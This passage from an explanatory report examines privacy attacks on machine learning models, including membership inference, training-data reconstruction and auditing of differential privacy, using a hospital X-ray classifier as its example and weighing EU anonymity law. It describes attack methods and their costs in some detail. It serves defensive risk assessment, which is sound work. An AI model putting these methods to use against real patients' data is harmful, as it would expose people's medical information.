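Once the hospital publishes its model's parameters, it can't take back the copies. An attacker can keep one for years and wait for a better attack, or for a data breach that supplies the missing shadow dataset. Attacks have improved quickly. Five years after the first shadow-model attack, LiRA identified far more members at the same false-positive rate.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, add that a defence which stops the strongest attacker also stops every weaker one, so its designer doesn't have to predict what real attackers will know. They also advise against relying on secrecy about the model or its training.

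A model that is safe against an all-powerful attacker is also safe against weaker ones, but failing that test doesn't mean a real outsider could learn private information from the model. Protecting a model against the all-powerful attacker also usually makes it less accurate.

### Averages hide the most exposed people

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the extreme example of a hypothetical "defence" that publishes only whether one particular patient was in the training data. It exposes that patient completely, but among 25,000 members it adds only 0.004 percentage points to an attack's true positive rate. Adding more patients to the test would make the defence look even safer.

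The same thing happens with real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images without any defence. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members on average. But when they calculated the TPR for each image separately across all the models, it was 99.9% for the most exposed image. No real attacker could match this exactly, because the researchers set each image's cut-off using thousands of models whose members they knew. Even so, the 4% average would understate the risk to a patient whose image was this exposed.

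Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out which records are most exposed in linear regression, a model simple enough to analyze exactly. With *n* training records and *p* features, the gap between a record's expected loss when left out and when included is roughly:

gap ≈ 2 × error² × unusualness / (n − p)

The error is how far the record's true answer lies from the general pattern, and unusualness is how far its features lie from typical ones. A patient with three times the error and four times the unusualness of another has a gap 36 times as large. The researchers apply similar formulas to the last layer of neural networks. The resulting score identified the most exposed records better than the loss did, and it requires only one trained model.

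### Five defences that looked safer than they were

Aerni and colleagues re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10, four designed for privacy and one general training method. They planted 500 images chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed real image, which avoided having to train thousands of models to find that image. They trained 64 models per defence, each with a random half of the planted images, and attacked each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gave about 16,000 guesses per defence on planted images that the attacked model had not seen in training, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

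They also adapted the attack and the planted images to each defence. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first for standard LiRA on ordinary images and then for the adapted test:

| Defence | Method | Ordinary images | Planted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for lower confidence and scrambles the confidence scores | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% |
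| SELENA | Learns each record's answer from models that did not train on it | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learns most of what it knows without labels | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| None | Standard training | 13.4% | 100% |

Data-free distillation looked like the safest defence on ordinary images but did nearly as badly as RelaxLoss on the planted ones. Its supporters had argued that it was private because its synthetic images don't look like the real ones.

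The weaknesses varied by defense. HAMP hides confidence scores but not the predicted label, so the attacker checked whether the model correctly classified 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image. SELENA's main step provably leaks nothing about a record when someone queries it only on that record, but the proof doesn't cover queries on similar records. If a mislabeled image has a near-duplicate in the training data, the wrong label can leak through the duplicate. The attack had a TPR of 13.8% with mislabeled images alone and 52.7% when, on average, half of them had such a duplicate.

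Part of the increase for MoCo came from giving the attacker extra access. On ordinary images, an adapted attack identified 3.6% of members from the model's outputs and 23.6% with direct access to its internal features. Planting unusual images raised the share identified to 65.0%.

The adapted test is deliberately harsh, and its planted images may not match the worst real record under every defence. Aerni and colleagues confirmed the match for undefended models, using 20,000 of them for comparison.

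### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces testing against known attacks with a mathematical limit. Let *M* be a randomized training procedure, let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one patient's X-ray can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, often 0.00001. An ε (epsilon) of 0 means the X-ray has no effect, an ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 8 allows a factor of about 3,000. An attacker who starts from a base rate of 1% can become at most 2.7% certain of membership when ε is 1, and at most 97% certain when ε is 8. These limits ignore δ and apply whatever shadow data the attacker has.

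Developers usually train such a model with DP-SGD. At each step, they calculate every record's gradient, shrink any that exceeds a fixed length, and add random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of only 60% at an ε of about 1, and above 80% at an ε of about 8. Ordinary training can exceed 99%.

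Aerni and colleagues also tried DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless. With a proven ε above 3,000, their model was 88% accurate and the attack identified 2.7% of planted members. With an ε above 100 million, it was 91% accurate and the attack identified 9.5%. Both did far better than the five defences in the table. But when the researchers pushed accuracy to nearly 92%, the attack identified 63.2%. A huge ε therefore doesn't prove that a model leaks badly, and the only way to find out whether it does is to attack it.

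### The attacker who knows every record but one

The guarantee has to hold for every dataset *D*, so it covers an attacker who knows every training record except one. Balle and colleagues call this an informed attacker and admit that it is unrealistic. Their attacker also has the model's parameters and knows the training procedure. If training involves no randomness, membership inference is trivial: the attacker can train one model with the patient's record and one without, then see which matches the hospital's model.

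They gave the attacker a harder task, reconstructing the missing record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, each on the known records plus one substitute image.
2. They train a second network to take a shadow model's parameters as input and produce the substitute image.
3. They feed the target's parameters to this network, which produces an estimate of the missing image.

This attack recovered recognizable CIFAR-10 images from a small classifier. The researchers then weakened the attacker. Using substitute images from CIFAR-100 made almost no difference, and seeing only the model's outputs made the reconstructions slightly worse. But the attacker did need to know the target model's random starting parameters. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack failed without them, even with 5 million shadow models. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model reveals most of this information,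 because anyone can download the starting parameters.

Differential privacy limits reconstruction too. When δ is 0:

chance of success with the model ≤ e^ε × best chance without it

Suppose an attacker who hasn't seen the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an image close enough to the patient's X-ray. With an ε of 8, access to the model can raise that chance to at most 0.3%. In membership inference, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether the patient was in the training data can become up to 99.97% certain at the same ε. A privacy guarantee can therefore protect the X-ray from reconstruction even when it is too weak to hide that the patient was in the data.

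### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

An audit uses the definition in reverse. Let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability of getting such a model is the TPR if the record was in the training data and the FPR if it was not, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, then, ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A claimed ε of 1 would therefore be wrong. The result is only a lower bound, because a better attack might show that ε is higher.

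Both rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for chance. Suppose they come from 1,000 models trained with the record and 1,000 trained without it. With 95% confidence limits, the TPR could be as low as 8.2% and the FPR as high as 1.8%, which lowers the bound from 2.3 to about 1.5. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversary Instantiation* that even an attack that made no mistakes in 1,000 trials would prove only that ε is at least 5.60.

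### The price of each assumption

Nasr and colleagues used this method to measure how much each of the attacker's powers matters. They trained models with DP-SGD on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and shopping records, and attacked them with six increasingly powerful attackers:

| What the attacker can do | Measured ε | Proven ε |
|---|---|---|
| Query the final model about a randomly chosen record | 0.31 | 4 |
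| Plant a record designed to change the model noticeably | About a tenth of the proven value | Several values |
| Also see the model after every training step | 0.25 | 2 |
| Also replace the planted record at every step | 0.37 | 2 |
| Submit a made-up gradient instead of a record | 0.3 | 1 |
| Also choose all the other training data | 3.6 | 4 |

The first row is for CIFAR-10 and the third and fourth are for shopping records, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the general pattern is clear. The first attacker demonstrated about 8% of the leakage that the proof allows, and the last demonstrated 90%.

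Sampling error also weakened the first result. The attack's TPR of 1.7% and FPR of 0.2% would suggest an ε of at least 2.1, but after allowing for chance, the researchers could claim only that ε was at least 0.31.

The last attacker builds a dataset that the untrained model already labels perfectly and sets the learning rate to zero, so the model learns nothing. With no other changes to hide it, the planted gradient is easy to detect. No hospital would train a model this way, but the privacy guarantee still has to cover this case.

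Seeing the model after every step helped the attacker little by itself. It helped more when the attacker could also change the planted record each time, so how much one ability helps depends on which others the attacker has. The paper is inconsistent about the last two attackers. It calls the fifth attack almost tight, although 0.3 is less than a third of 1, and it says in one place that controlling the other data helped significantly and in another that it helped only marginally.

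Which row applies to a real system depends on how that system works. The outsider at the hospital's website belongs in the first row, and someone who can slip an X-ray into the archive belongs in the second. The fifth row describes powers that a dishonest hospital really has in federated learning.

### Near-tight audits that see only the final model

The figures for the weaker attackers were low partly because the attacks used were weak. Modi and colleagues describe two later studies, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro in 2024 and by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot in 2025, which came close to the proven ε using only the final model. The 2024 study did this with a planted image, without controlling any gradients. An owner who relied on the 2021 figures would have underestimated what such an attacker could do.

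But the newer audits also took two statistical shortcuts. They used the same models to choose the best cut-off and to measure its success, so a cut-off could look better than it was by chance. They also assumed that the attack's error rates follow a formula based on normal curves. When Modi and colleagues chose the cut-off on separate models, the estimates were often 3 to 10 times less tight.

### Less leakage, or blind audits?

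Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD so that it does better in audits. After each pass over the data, their method drops the records with the most extreme gradients, usually five per class. Over 100 passes, this removes 10% of CIFAR-10.

The proven ε stays the same because each record's score depends only on that record and the current model. Suppose one dataset has records scoring 9, 7, 4 and 2, and another has the same records plus one scoring 8. Dropping the two highest-scoring records from each leaves 4 and 2 in the first and 7, 4 and 2 in the second, so the datasets still differ by one record. The rest of the proof then works as before.

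The table shows the measured ε for models with a proven ε of 10, using three kinds of planted image:

| Planted image | Digits, unfiltered | Digits, filtered | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool a classifier | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabeled | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Built from the rarest pattern in the data | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Filtering lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less in these tests, but by more than four points on shopping records at the same ε.

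These figures use both statistical shortcuts, which makes the leakage look as large as possible. With a stricter method, the audit of the small CIFAR-10 network found no leakage from a blank planted image, whether or not the researchers filtered the data. A measured ε of 0 from 400 models can therefore mean that the audit was too small to detect anything. On handwritten digits, a larger audit with 1,000 models and the strict method measured an ε of 0.89 without filtering and 0 with it.

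Modi and colleagues accept that either the filtered models leak less than the theory allows or audits need better tests. Several results favor the first explanation. The label-only attack identified 28.5% of planted members under HAMP but 0.95% with filtering and no DP-SGD noise. The researchers also tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but their most successful attempts lasted only about 17 of the 100 passes on average. Removing the most exposed records can make others more exposed (the privacy onion effect), so they also audited every remaining digit image. None leaked as much as the planted image had without filtering.

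The second explanation is hard to rule out because the filter removes the kind of record that auditors plant. The researchers could defeat the filter when they let the attacker submit gradients directly. They planted two groups of gradients that cancelled each other out, sized so that the filter would remove only one group. The measured ε for the whole set of planted records rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This doesn't contradict the proven limit of 10, which applies to a single record. The researchers failed to reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs, so it threatens federated learning more than a hospital that trains on its own archive.

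For that hospital, the evidence indicates that leakage fell for the planted records tested so far. But the hospital can't rely on a measured ε near zero as it could on a proven one, because the proof still allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and nobody knows whether a future attack will get closer to that limit.

Filtering also affects which patients the model learns from. In a test with colored digits, the filter removed every image from groups that made up 0.5% of their class, and 21% to 28% of the images from groups that made up 5%. Rare records are often the most at risk of exposure, so a hospital that uses filtering to protect patients with an unusual disease may end up with a model that can't recognize the disease.

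## How can tests of assumptions be turned into an estimate of risk?

The hospital has a legal reason to ask which attacks are realistic. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. If the hospital's trained model contains no such information, the hospital can share the model without following the GDPR's rules. Under Recital 26, a passage that explains how to read the regulation, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. An attack that any registered doctor could run would count, but one that requires a copy of the hospital's locked archive probably would not.

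### What the law treats as a realistic attack

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies Recital 26 to AI models and concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining that data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. The opinion doesn't put a number on "insignificant".

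Regulators should consider the training data and the model, how the owner releases the model, what extra information an attacker could get (such as a shadow dataset), how much time and money that would take, and what technology allows now or soon. The opinion accepts that a model for employees only may need less testing than one that anyone can download, but the owner still has to consider what would happen if the parameters leaked. It also says that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

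The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted as a draft in July 2026, go into more detail. The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy (2026), so the final text may differ. Following the EU's Court of Justice, the draft says that an attack may not be "reasonably likely" if it is impossible, if it takes disproportionate time, money and labor, or if the law forbids it. The board reads these exceptions narrowly:

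- An attacker who lacks the skill can hire someone who has it.
- A contract is not a law, so the hospital can't rely on terms of use that forbid attacks.
- Even a legal ban may not count if there is evidence that people ignore it.
- Owners should be wary of arguing that nobody has a motive, because motives are hard to judge and can change.

The board says that time and money would not generally stop someone from running known techniques, but that the extra information may be hard to get. It therefore expects a lack of data to stop more attackers than a lack of computing power.

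The draft also includes a test similar to researchers' baselines. The tester compares what someone can infer about a patient from the released data with what they could infer from a version made without that patient's record. If the inference works equally well with both versions, it comes from general patterns and doesn't count against the data's anonymity. By this standard, most of the attribute inference that Jayaraman and Evans measured would not count.

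In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this (the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, but *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported in July that the lawmaker drafting it also opposed the change. The test in Recital 26 still applies for now, though a working paper from the Council of the EU proposed moving its "reasonably likely" wording into the binding text.

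### Five conditions for a serious threat

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* turns the question into a checklist. An attack on a classifier is a real threat to privacy, it argues, only if all five of these conditions hold:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure potential | The training data covers a whole population, people who match what the attacker knows all share the same secret value, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible |
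| Target not overfitted | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data |
| Competitive target | Accuracy on new data is within 5% of the best published result |
| Reliable inference | The attack finds some members with almost no false alarms, and its precision is at least 95% at a base rate of 10% |
| Feasible cost | The attacker trains at most one extra model, uses a fairly simple decision rule and sends at most 500 queries per record |

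The researchers applied the last four conditions to 13 well-known attacks, which earlier papers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Many papers left out the necessary figures. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 failed that condition. Only 12 of the 50 that reported the target's accuracy used a competitive target. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61, although in some of these it found only one to three members. Eight of the 13 attacks required too many resources.

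No combination met all four conditions. Every reliable result came from either a resource-intensive attack or an overfitted target, so the missing figures don't explain why none qualified. The closest was an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier. The attack identified just one member and fell short of the conditions only because it needed 50 extra models.

None of the datasets met the first condition, because none covered a whole population. The review describes a paradox. If the training data leaves people out, anyone the attacker matches to a record can say it belongs to someone else with the same known details. But if the data includes everyone, the attacker already knew the person was a member. The researchers conclude that membership inference is a weak threat to classifiers. They advise owners whose data doesn't meet the first condition to avoid privacy protections that could make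 a model less accurate.

### Does the attacker need certainty?

The paradox applies to an attacker who uses membership to find out something else about a person. It matters little when membership itself is the secret, as the review partly accepts in its examples of addiction treatment and mental health studies. An attacker who correctly finds a patient in the cancer immunotherapy model's training data learns that the patient had cancer, even though most people with cancer are missing from the data.

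Requiring 95% precision is also too strict for many attackers. Suppose an insurer would save €900 by refusing an applicant with a serious illness, and would lose €100 by wrongly refusing a healthy one. Refusing someone pays off when the chance of illness is above:

loss from a wrong guess / (gain from a right guess + loss from a wrong guess) = 100 / (900 + 100) = 10%

This insurer would act on a flag that is usually wrong. A cut-off of 95% makes sense only for an attacker who loses 19 times as much from a wrong guess as they gain from a right one, such as a newspaper that fears a libel suit. A patient also benefits less from being able to deny a flag if the insurer never explains its decision.

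The EDPB draft also accepts results that are less than certain, as long as they are reliable enough, in the circumstances, for someone to single people out and treat them differently. In one of its examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organization but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack doesn't count. A membership attack that is right about only 5% of the people it flags might not count either, unless the attacker could easily investigate those people further.

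### Is a hundred times the target's training cost too much?

The review treats an attack as disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target. This makes small models look safe because they are cheap to train. In the 2026 re-test of LiRA, training one CIFAR-10 target took about 7 minutes, and training the 256 shadow models took about 29 hours. At an assumed hardware price of €2 per hour, the attack would cost about €58 in computing time. Almost anyone could afford that, but the attack would still count as disproportionate because it costs far more than training the target.

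For large models, by contrast, the rule allows attackers too many resources. It accepts training one extra model even when the target is a large language model, which would require another pretraining run on trillions of tokens. A better rule would compare the attack's cost in euros with what the answer is worth to the attacker, which is how the EDPB draft treats the value of identifying someone.

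Another problem with the accuracy limits is that a small difference can decide the result. The review takes 99.5% as the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a competitive target must reach about 94.5%. The standard targets in the LiRA re-test reached 93.6%. They would pass the overfitting condition, with a gap of about 6 points, and LiRA's precision against them was 99% at a base rate of 10% with a very strict cut-off. The attack therefore fails on cost and because the target's accuracy is less than one point too low. A hospital with few patients might also use a model whose accuracy is well below the best published result because it can't train a better one.

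The overfitting condition can be too lenient, because it ignores the loss ratio, which was 71 for the same CIFAR-10 targets.

The checklist is still useful for reading the literature. Only 7 of the 37 combinations that reported enough information used a target that was both competitive and not overfitted, which is a good reason to discount published success rates. But its pass-or-fail conditions can't show how close an attack came to working, or how much the risk would change if an attacker got better data.

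### A procedure for estimating the risk

The hospital could instead estimate how many patients an attack would expose and how much that number depends on each assumption. It would take these steps:

1. Describe the attacker, the records they hold, and what a correct or incorrect flag could do to a person.
2. List everything the attack assumes about data, access, knowledge of the architecture, computing power and the target.
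3. Estimate how often each assumption holds, as a range. The hospital's own account rules and logs are better evidence than a survey such as the one from 2023, in which outsiders could query 37% of systems and see the outputs.
4. Measure the attack's success with each assumption and without it. When an assumption fails, let the attacker switch to the best attack that doesn't need it.
5. Remove assumptions together as well as separately, because losing one can matter more when another is already missing, as Abdollahi and colleagues found with white-box access and shadow data.
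6. Subtract the success of a blind baseline with the same auxiliary data.
7. Report the number of people exposed as a range, along with the precision, the cost to the attacker and the harm. Report the most exposed patients separately.

The measurements in steps 4 to 6 come from experiments, but some of the estimates in step 3 will be guesses. Keeping the two separate lets a reader who disagrees with a guess replace it without repeating the experiments.

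### The hospital case with numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment. Suppose an imaging company takes chest X-rays for many clinics, and an attacker gets 10,000 people's X-rays after a breach. A hospital trained its classifier on X-rays from 100 of these people, so the base rate is 1%. The attacker wants to identify those 100 people.

With good shadow data, the attack flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members as members, but with poor shadow data it flags 0.5% of members and 1% of non-members. The blind baseline is an attacker who knows only the patients' ages and addresses, and 2% of the people this attacker picks are members.

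| | Good shadow data | Poor shadow data |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (of 100) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Non-members flagged (of 9,900) | about 10 | 99 |
| Precision | about 50% | 0.5% |
| Members found by the blind baseline with as many picks | 0.4 | 2 |

With good data, the model helps the attacker find 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 extra members, but with poor data, the attacker would do better to pick names at random. An attacker who realizes this will ignore the model and gain nothing from it, while one who doesn't may act against 99 people whose X-rays the hospital never used. Those people could suffer too, for example if an insurer believes the flags, so an attack can do harm even when it is poor at finding members.

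The attacker also needs an account that shows confidence scores and allows at least 10,000 queries. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they get one, and that 40% of attackers with such an account also have good shadow data. The expected number of extra members exposed is:

25% × 40% × 9.6 = about 1

This is an average. The model exposes about ten extra members one time in ten, and none the rest of the time.

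### Which input matters most?

To find out, the hospital can change one input at a time and keep the others at their original values:

| Input | Low value | High value | Extra members exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of enough access | 5% | 75% | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| Chance of good shadow data, given access | 10% | 90% | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| TPR with good shadow data | 0.5% | 16% | 0.03 to 1.5 |
| Precision of the blind baseline | 1% | 10% | 1.0 to 0.8 |

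The TPR has the greatest proportional effect, changing the estimate by a factor of about 50 across its range. That range comes from the LiRA re-test at an FPR of 0.1%. The low value is for CIFAR-10 models that started from a pretrained network, and the high value is for CIFAR-100 models with standard training. The hospital can measure the TPR on its own model and lower it by limiting overfitting.

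The ranking depends on the ranges. If the hospital didn't know whether outsiders could get enough queries, and put the chance between 0.1% and 75%, access would matter most. The hospital could quickly narrow that range by checking its own account limits.

The number of members exposed also doesn't reflect some important changes. If the FPR with good data were 1% instead of 0.1%, the attack would still flag 10 members, but it would also flag 99 non-members, so its precision would fall from about 50% to 9%. A precision of 9% would be useless to the newspaper but almost good enough for the insurer.

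### What the attack would cost

Suppose that training shadow models on X-rays takes 30 times as long as it did for CIFAR-10. Training would then take 870 hours and cost €1,740 at €2 per hour. The attacker also needs a diagnosis for each X-ray as its label. If the stolen files include the doctors' reports, the labels cost nothing, and the attack costs about €170 per correctly flagged member. If the attacker has to pay a radiologist €5 per image, labeling all 10,000 images costs €50,000, and the total rises to about €5,200 per correctly flagged member.

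Data therefore accounts for most of the cost unless the stolen files included it, which fits the EDPB's view of the obstacles. Labeling the images with a public X-ray model might save money, but labeling errors could weaken the attack. A better-trained target also raises the cost. If the TPR fell from 10% to 0.5%, each correct flag would cost 20 times as much.

Whether anyone would pay depends on what a flag reveals. If the hospital had trained only on patients from its cancer ward, a flag would be worth more because it would reveal that someone had been a patient there, although the attack would expose the same number of people. The estimate should therefore state the harm separately from the number of people exposed.

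### When the assumptions depend on each other

The calculation multiplied 25% by 40%, the share of attackers with enough access who also had good shadow data. It would be wrong to use the share among all attackers. Suppose only 10% of all possible attackers have good data, but 40% of those with an account do, because many of them are doctors who can also get X-rays from their own hospitals. Multiplying 25% by 10% would give a risk of 2.5%, a quarter of the correct 10%.

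The breach creates another dependence between conditions. The attacker needed the patients' X-rays to run the attack, and the same 10,000 images could serve as shadow data, so someone who meets the first condition is much more likely to meet the second. A breach at the hospital itself could supply both the model's parameters and similar X-rays.

Dependence can also lower the risk. A hospital that limits queries and checks users' identities may also be more careful about overfitting, so an attacker with good data would be less likely to find a model that is both open and badly trained. The hospital should build its estimate from a few whole scenarios, such as a curious doctor, a buyer of stolen files and a dishonest employee, and estimate the inputs within each.

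Considering whole scenarios also helps account for attackers who have alternative methods. An estimate that treats every condition on a long list as essential will produce a tiny probability. But an attacker without good shadow data may use quantile regression, or compare the hospital's model with a public one. The hospital should include these alternatives in its estimate, counting each attacker only once even if they could use several.

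Dependence between the inputs also affects the final range. The model exposes about 0.001 extra members when access, data and TPR are all at their low values, and about 10 when all three are at their high values. Both extremes would be unlikely if the inputs were independent. But a single breach could raise several inputs together, which makes the upper extreme more plausible, so the hospital shouldn't report only the central estimate of 1.

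### From the average patient to the most exposed one

The legal test asks about every person in the training data, so the hospital also needs an estimate for individuals. In the original scenario, the attack has a 1% chance of correctly flagging an average member:

25% × 40% × 10% = 1%

Some patients may be as exposed as the image that LiRA identified almost every time in the tests by Aerni and colleagues. For them, the last figure in the calculation would be close to 100%, and their overall chance of exposure close to 10%. The hospital would have trouble calling that risk insignificant, even though the expected number of people exposed is only about one.

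These figures assume that someone already has the patients' X-rays and wants to attack. Including the chance of a breach that exposes the X-rays would lower the figures, and would be reasonable if the hospital wants to compare this risk with others. Arguing that anyone is unlikely to want to attack is weaker in law, given the EDPB's warning about motives.

Publishing the model's parameters would change the estimate much more. Everyone would have access, and an attacker could keep a copy until better shadow data became available. If the chance of good data eventually reached 90%, the model would expose about 9 extra members instead of 1, and the most exposed patient's chance of being correctly flagged would rise from about 10% to about 90%. The EDPB recommends leaving a safety margin for such changes and repeating the assessment periodically. A hospital that keeps the model on its own website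 can restrict access if the estimate worsens.
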